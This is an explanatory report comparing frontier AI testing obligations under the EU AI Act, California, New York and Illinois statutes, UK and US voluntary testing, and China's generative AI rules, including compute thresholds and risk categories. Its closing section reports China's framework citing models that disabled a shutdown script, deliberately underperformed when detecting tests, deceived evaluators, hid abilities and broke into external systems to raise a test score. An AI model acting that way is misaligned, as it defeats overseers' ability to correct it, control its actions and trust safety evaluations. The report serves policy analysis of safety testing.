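# Frontier AI model testing obligations in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China

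## The four regimes and how they came about

Testing obligations for frontier AI require developers of the most capable models to check them for severe dangers and report what they find, usually before release. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have written such obligations into law, while the United Kingdom and the US federal government rely on voluntary arrangements. China instead requires a security assessment of generative AI services before they open to the public, regardless of the size of the underlying model. A company that offers one model worldwide has to deal with all four regimes.

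### Models and tests

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing computer code and answering scientific questions. Developers train one by having computers adjust a very large set of numerical parameters (the model's weights) using a large body of data. In ordinary usage, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability.

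Statutes need a more precise definition, so the three state laws set a threshold for the computation used in training. They define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (FLOP) in total. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The nearest EU category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

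A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something gravely harmful or help a person do it. For biological weapons, testers want to know whether the model would give a novice help that the novice could not easily get elsewhere. They might give people with no laboratory training the same problems about a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one. Half of the group can use the model and half has only a search engine, and the gap between their scores estimates how much the model helps. A wide gap gives the developer reason to add safeguards or hold the model back. A narrow gap is harder to interpret, because the testers may have set poor problems or failed to draw out what the model can do.

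In practice, test results are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

### Laws, codes, standards and agreements

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they consent, and a public authority can penalise a breach. The EU's AI Act and the three state statutes are laws in this sense. China's Interim Measures come from government ministries rather than the legislature, but they also bind service providers.

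Signing the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional. The AI Act sets out the duties in general terms, and the Code describes steps a company can take to show it has met them. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. Meta is one company that declined to sign, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

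A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, and usually comes from a standards body. It gains legal weight when a law refers to it, as the AI Act does with harmonised standards. In China, for example, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, covering training data, the model and the provider's safeguards. Providers used them to carry out the assessment that the Interim Measures require, and regulators used them as a reference. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

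Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may let a government institute test a model before release and may later stop doing so without breaking any law.

In the US states, a company's promises and its legal duties are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Each statute requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) to write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The state can penalise the company for not following its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes it a violation for a developer to fail to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and New York and California have equivalent provisions. An awkward side effect is that a developer that promises more exposes itself to more liability. The statutes make evasion harder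 by listing the subjects a framework must address (the same ten in Illinois and New York), but they leave the content to the company.

### The European Union

The AI Act is a single regulation that covers AI across the whole economy and applies directly in every member state. Under Chapter V, all providers of general-purpose models must meet documentation requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises the providers.

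The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how to carry out these general duties. A signatory writes a safety framework, follows it, and sends the AI Office a confidential model report before the model goes on the EU market. Signatories of the chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of the four regimes, the EU's most directly requires developers, by statute, to test frontier models for dangers of the kind described above.

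### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely and define many terms in nearly the same words. All three require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois also requires a yearly compliance audit by an outside party. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because developers deploy their models in these states and the rest of the country at the same time.

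None of the three statutes prescribes a particular test, but three requirements together create a duty to test. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer must comply with the framework, and the transparency report must summarise the assessments and their results. METR concludes from the Illinois version of these provisions that the assessments themselves are compulsory. That is a fair reading for large developers, but it does not apply to a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, which has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses.

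As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier models, though members of Congress have proposed several. The federal government instead tests models with their developers' consent through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.

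### The United Kingdom

Testing is also voluntary in Britain. The AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. No UK statute requires developers to submit a model for testing before release or to wait for the institute's findings. The institute's influence depends on what it can offer developers, mainly technical expertise, and on their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

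### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services regulate services, whereas the EU and US rules regulate models and their developers. Seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public within mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or internal business uses that do not reach the public. A first draft, in April 2023, covered more uses and imposed more duties, but the drafters cut it back after consultation.

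Before launch, a provider of a public service goes through filing, a CAC assessment and registration procedure that includes a security assessment. The Measures build on narrower rules for recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022) and, like them, focus mainly on the content that reaches the public. A Chinese security assessment and a Californian transparency report on the same model may therefore have little testing in common.

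### When the duties begin

Published summaries sometimes give different dates, partly because legislators changed some dates after the laws passed and partly because different duties under the same law start at different times. The table uses the dates in the legal texts where they set one.

| Date | Instrument | What begins | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China's Interim Measures | Duties on public generative AI services | The Measures themselves |
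| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act, Chapter V | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Article 113(b) |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Ordinary start date for a statute signed in September 2025 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Commission's power to investigate, order corrections and fine | Article 113, general start date |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | All duties on developers | 2026 amending act, section 3 |
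| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure filing, whistleblower protection | Sections 18(a) and 99 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework and annual compliance audit | Section 10(a) and (d) |

The gap between the two EU dates causes the most confusion. Chapter V has applied since August 2025, but Article 101, on fines for model providers, did not apply until August 2026, according to the current text of Article 113 in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For that year, companies had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, as Soares (2026) explained shortly before the change in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers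 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 111 gives providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

News of a "delay" to the AI Act has added to the confusion. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act so that the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain uses in employment and education, now start in December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

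New York also delayed its effective date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original text would have taken effect ninety days later, in March 2026. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changed the effective date to 1 January 2027.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the framework and audit requirements, which start in 2028. So transparency reports and incident reports are also required from 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the disclosure filing and whistleblower duties as starting that year. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, because California has required large frontier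 developers to have such a framework since January 2026.

### Where the rules came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three enacted state laws use the same figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high computing thresholds in the state bills to Biden's order.

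Days after the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their declaration identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse and loss of control, and the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to assess severe risks and publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts twenty signatories. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

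California's first attempt to legislate went well beyond that practice. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on suppliers of computing power. After heavy industry opposition, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53, also by Wiener, took up key elements of that report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. New York then aligned RAISE with SB 53, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

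New York's legislators acknowledged in their findings that frameworks were a best practice the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. They justified a statute because not all developers disclosed enough, or did so consistently. On this account, the law makes a common practice compulsory and uniform. The state laws therefore began from what the leading companies were already willing to do.

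The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with particular uses of AI in mind. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations after ChatGPT's release. The detail is in the Code, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with input from companies and civil society groups.

Some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code's safety provisions. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright, and a lead writer of the California report with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani and Singer are also in the writing group of Bengio's report. Their role in the American statutes was advisory. Three advocacy groups, Economic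 Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists them as the bill's source. The overlap in people helps to explain why the EU and US texts share so much vocabulary. The companies' own frameworks probably explain more of the similarity in substance, since they were in use before either the Code or SB 53 existed. CSIS likewise attributes the convergence to governments and companies shaping each other's rules.

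## Deciding whether a model is covered

In the EU and the three US states, deciding whether a model is covered starts with an estimate of its training compute. The EU and US texts share much of their vocabulary, but the states' threshold is ten times the EU's. In China, coverage depends on who can use the service. The UK has no legal trigger for testing obligations. A developer can work out most of this before training begins.

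### Estimating training compute

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

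Consider a developer with revenue of $2 billion a year and three models:

- Model A has 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Its training took 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Model B has 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Its training took 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Model C took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer runs it as a public chatbot in China.

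The formula suits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, better than it suits reinforcement learning. In that later stage, the model produces many trial answers and the developer adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Producing an answer takes only about 2N operations per token, and the developer may discard many answers without using them to adjust the model. The developer therefore has to count the operations in this stage separately, for instance from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

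### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since that is hard to apply to a particular model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative test. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). In The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson described the criterion as fairly straightforward.

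The 10^23 FLOP threshold is also low. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*, the guidelines' examples are eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND estimate, a model with 3.8 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 4.4 trillion tokens, and a model of that size can run on a laptop. Models A, B and C are all far above the threshold. The test is only indicative, though, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general enough to qualify, however much compute its training took.

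The duty to test for systemic risks starts at a much higher level of compute. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, the total includes compute used for everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model has produced). Model A exceeds the threshold by a fifth. If its developer had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and whether the model exceeded the threshold would have depended on how much compute the later stages added.

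Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the developer of Model A will normally know before training ends that the model will pass 10^25. The notice may therefore be due months before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as METR points out, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that plans an EU release would still be unwise to rely on that exclusion to postpone the notice.

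With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. Model A's developer might be able to make this argument, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model trained with a tenth of Model B's compute may be well behind them. But efficient training could have brought Model A close to the frontier, so the developer would need test results to show that it is behind.

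The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. If the developer also offered Model C in Europe and it became popular with businesses, the Commission could still designate it, even though its training used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

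#### Modifying someone else's model

Most European companies that work with general-purpose models adapt existing ones. The guidelines make such a company the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this is judged case by case, but that a change is generally presumed significant when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case. To become the provider of a modified Model B, a company would have to use more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times the total used to train Model A.

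Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if they cannot reasonably estimate it, the guidelines replace the one-third figure with a third of the relevant threshold. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and, according to the law firm Freshfields, a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. This fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. A company that could not estimate Model B's compute would face a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of the limit if the developer had published the figure.

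According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat the original developer's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, so the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. Those companies' obligations cover only the modification.

### The US states

SB 53 is more explicit than the other laws about which compute counts towards its threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition, which adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone falls below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier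 model halfway through reinforcement learning.

A company can become a frontier developer sooner. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and the definition includes compute that the person "intends to use". A company that plans the reinforcement learning from the outset is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining.

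The same definition refers to the compute that one person uses. A company that fine-tunes Model B with 10^24 FLOP ends up with a model above the 10^26 threshold, but the company has used far less than that itself, so on a plain reading it is not a frontier developer. Oddly, if one company did the 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and an unrelated company did the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, neither would be a frontier developer on this reading, even though the resulting model would be a frontier model. California's Attorney General might well dispute this, but the wording gives the two companies a reasonable argument.

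Most of the duties also apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the two tests are combined to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. Revenue from any source counts, so a small AI laboratory inside a large retail group would meet the threshold. Investment is not revenue, so a start-up with billions in funding but no sales would fall below it, however large its model. New York and Illinois use the same two tests.

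The example developer has four times the required revenue, so Model B makes it a large frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report when it releases Model B, but not when it releases Model A or Model C, because neither is a frontier model. Without Model B, the company would have no duties under these statutes, despite its revenue.

### China

The Chinese rules contain no compute threshold. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from 2018, that category includes forums, chat rooms, public accounts, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take particular action. A chatbot that answers the public's questions on any subject is hard to exclude, and providers generally treat it as included.

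Model C therefore needs to be filed, although its training compute was half the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a twentieth of the US threshold. A public chatbot running on a model a thousand times smaller would also need to be filed.

The Measures also exclude research and internal use. A company could train a model larger than Model B in China and use it internally to write software or run experiments without having to file. A Chinese company that supplies a model to business customers for their internal work is also outside the Measures, but a customer that builds a public service on the model becomes a provider itself. The US state laws, by contrast, apply from the start of training, and California requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

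A public chatbot in China normally needs two separate filings, a procedure Chinese practitioners call "dual filing". The algorithm filing is required by earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and records what the algorithm does and who is responsible for it. The generative AI filing covers the whole service, including its training data, answers and safeguards, and goes through the provincial internet regulator to the CAC. A service that only connects to a model that has already been filed can usually complete a lighter local registration instead of the generative AI filing.

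### The United Kingdom and the US federal government

Britain does not impose a testing duty based on compute, revenue or type of service. The US federal government also sets no legal trigger, although the executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark, rather than a compute figure, to identify "covered frontier models".

Once all three state laws are in force, the three models come out as follows.

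| Model | Training compute | EU | California, New York and Illinois | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Filing only if offered to the public there | No legal duty |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model from a large frontier developer | Filing only if offered to the public there | No legal duty |
| C | 5 × 10^24 | If on the EU market, a general-purpose model; systemic risk only by designation | Not a frontier model | Filing and security assessment | No legal duty |

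### How well compute identifies dangerous models

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can plan its tests and paperwork accordingly. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing. A company that tested badly or avoided testing could then conclude that the law did not apply. Outsiders can also check compute use to some extent through physical evidence such as chips and electricity use.

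A compute threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not measure danger precisely. For some years it did that reasonably well, because developers who used similar methods got more capable models by using more compute. But methods improve. If a developer learns to get the same capability from a third of the compute, the new model can fall below a threshold that covered an equally capable older one.

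Anthropic has now provided strong evidence that this is happening. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 2026 post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its research. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low simply because it leaves out a later stage of training.

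Under SB 53, a Claude model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model, so Anthropic can release it without publishing a transparency report or a summary of any assessment of its catastrophic risks. Anthropic's duties as a company depend on whether any of its other models crossed the threshold, and the word "most" in the disclosure does not rule that out. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the disclosure consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable model lines, having used more compute. If even one model crossed the threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The definition refers to a person who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no date on which that status lapses. But the framework has to cover only frontier models, so the company could lawfully leave the others out.

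Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A new company that keeps every training run below 10^26 operations is more troubling, because it would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue and however capable its models. Its revenue would not matter because the revenue test applies only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers. In the EU, the same company's models would probably be presumed to pose systemic risk unless they took less than 10^25 operations to train, and the Commission could designate them even then. California has no equivalent power, which seems a more serious flaw in SB 53 than the particular threshold the legislature chose.

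Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of it never appears in the total for a single model. The EU's recital expressly counts synthetic data generation, while California's definition does not mention it. A developer could use a lot of compute to train a large model, train a smaller one on its answers, and reasonably argue under California's definition that only the smaller model's own training counts.

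#### Checking the figure from outside

The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. Anthropic says people have tended to overestimate how much compute its models used. Nesov, for instance, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. Compute is hard to estimate partly because operations vary in how much work they involve. Chips can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, but the state definitions count both alike.

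Researchers nonetheless rely on such estimates to decide which companies are at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts California's threshold and uses published third-party estimates to place France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below it. Overestimates would not change that result, since the true figures would be even lower. But overestimates make it harder for a regulator to challenge a company that claims to be just under the threshold.

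#### Possible replacements

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for large developers should fall to 10^25. That would bring Model A under the US laws and match the EU's presumption. It would not solve the underlying problem, because further efficiency improvements would make the lower threshold less effective too.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits on AI development, and Kaplan's post is largely a response to that idea. As a legal trigger, it could select the wrong models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.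 A threshold between the two losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model. A developer can also easily make loss look worse without harming the finished product, whereas a poor score on a capability index would require either a worse product or a false report.

Kaplan prefers keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these give a fuller picture of a model, but most are available only once the model exists, so a statute that used the combination as its sole trigger would lose the advance notice that makes compute attractive. A threshold based on a company's spending on AI development would keep that notice. Better algorithms alone would also reduce spending less than they reduce compute, at least if the spending figure included experiments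 as well as final training runs.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to set a low compute threshold, so that developers know early to expect duties, and let the regulator exempt weak models above it and add dangerous ones below it. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. The drawback is that much depends on the Commission's judgement, and a company with a model below the threshold cannot be certain that the model will remain uncovered.

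### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they make smaller training runs more dangerous, while cheaper hardware can justify raising it because many ordinary developers become able to exceed the current figure. The indicative 10^23 figure is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

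In California, the legislature must adopt any change to the definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make annual recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. The department closed its public input form at the start of June 2026, but its duty to assess recent evidence gives it good reason to consider what Anthropic has revealed since then.

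The department may struggle to satisfy all of the statutory criteria. It must keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the actual frontier, while aiming for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that others can verify. The last three criteria favour a test based on compute. The department must also align with any federal definition so far as that is consistent with the statute's purposes. When the law passed, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) described the annual review mainly as a safeguard against the law's scope growing too wide as cheaper computing brought more companies over the threshold. A year later, the more pressing concern is that leading models may fall below it.

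In November 2026, California published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopted them as written, the state's compute threshold would matter less, though lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing a small developer could reasonably bear.

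China has no compute threshold, so the CAC and the other ministries can widen or narrow coverage through new rules or through how they interpret a service's capacity to shape opinion. New York and Illinois have written the 10^26 threshold into their own statutes, so a change in California would not affect theirs. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, Model A would need a transparency report there but still not count as a frontier model in New York or Illinois.

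## Choosing which dangers to test for

Once a developer knows that the law covers a model, it has to decide which dangers to test for. The EU and US lists both include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but differences in their wording change the tests. The list that providers use for filing in China mostly concerns the content that services show the public.

### The European Union

A signatory of the Code has to assess four named risks for every model with systemic risk, however unlikely it considers them. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines them:

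- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: risks from enabling "attacks or accidents", for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: the danger that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off.
- Cyber offence: risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by automating the search for software flaws.
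- Harmful manipulation: risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", where the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The signatory must look for further systemic risks. It starts from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and lists those the model could plausibly cause. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

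A risk on that list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. These conditions exclude many risks. For example, weaker models can already write hateful text, so a developer can argue that this risk is not specific to advanced ones. That argument would be harder to make about concentration of power if the developer's model could do the work of a whole government department. The experts who chaired the drafting want the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

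For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios of how it could cause harm and evaluates the model. It must also define measurable risk levels for the four named risks, based on the model's capabilities, but may use other criteria for the remaining risks if levels do not suit them. The list does not bind companies that have not signed the Code, but they would find it hard to justify leaving out any of the four.

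### The US states

SB 53 names fewer dangers and adds a threshold of harm. Under the text in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

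- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

METR lists the same risks for New York and Illinois. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the California law does not address more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

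The condition about human oversight greatly affects cyber testing. Suppose a criminal group uses Model B to write code that shuts down a hospital network, and directs the attack at every step. This is a central case of cyber offence under the Code, but it is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many patients die, because people supervised the model throughout.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of thousands of users in separate conversations would fall outside the definition, even if many of them died.

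SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A weapons test therefore needs to compare the model's help with what people can find without it, as the experiment described earlier did by giving one group only a search engine. Other foundation models do not count as public sources, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

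### China's filing standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (national standard GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
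| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, misuse of a person's likeness, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

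These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the full bank needs at least 2,000, so providers choose where to put the other 870.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. The standard has practical force because it is used in filing, a role mentioned in its introduction. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter provisions, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

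None of the 31 risks is a model's ability to help build a weapon, attack a network or escape control. A provider could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but the assessor would judge whether the answer was unacceptable, not whether it would help someone make or use the gas.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's guidance covers much of what the filing standard leaves out. TC260, the standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

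The framework is not legally binding, but regulators may still use it. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick for supervising companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes specific forms of loss of control, in which models take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse once they detected a test, or broke into real external systems to improve a test score. TC260 recognises that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. The preface adds the concern that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

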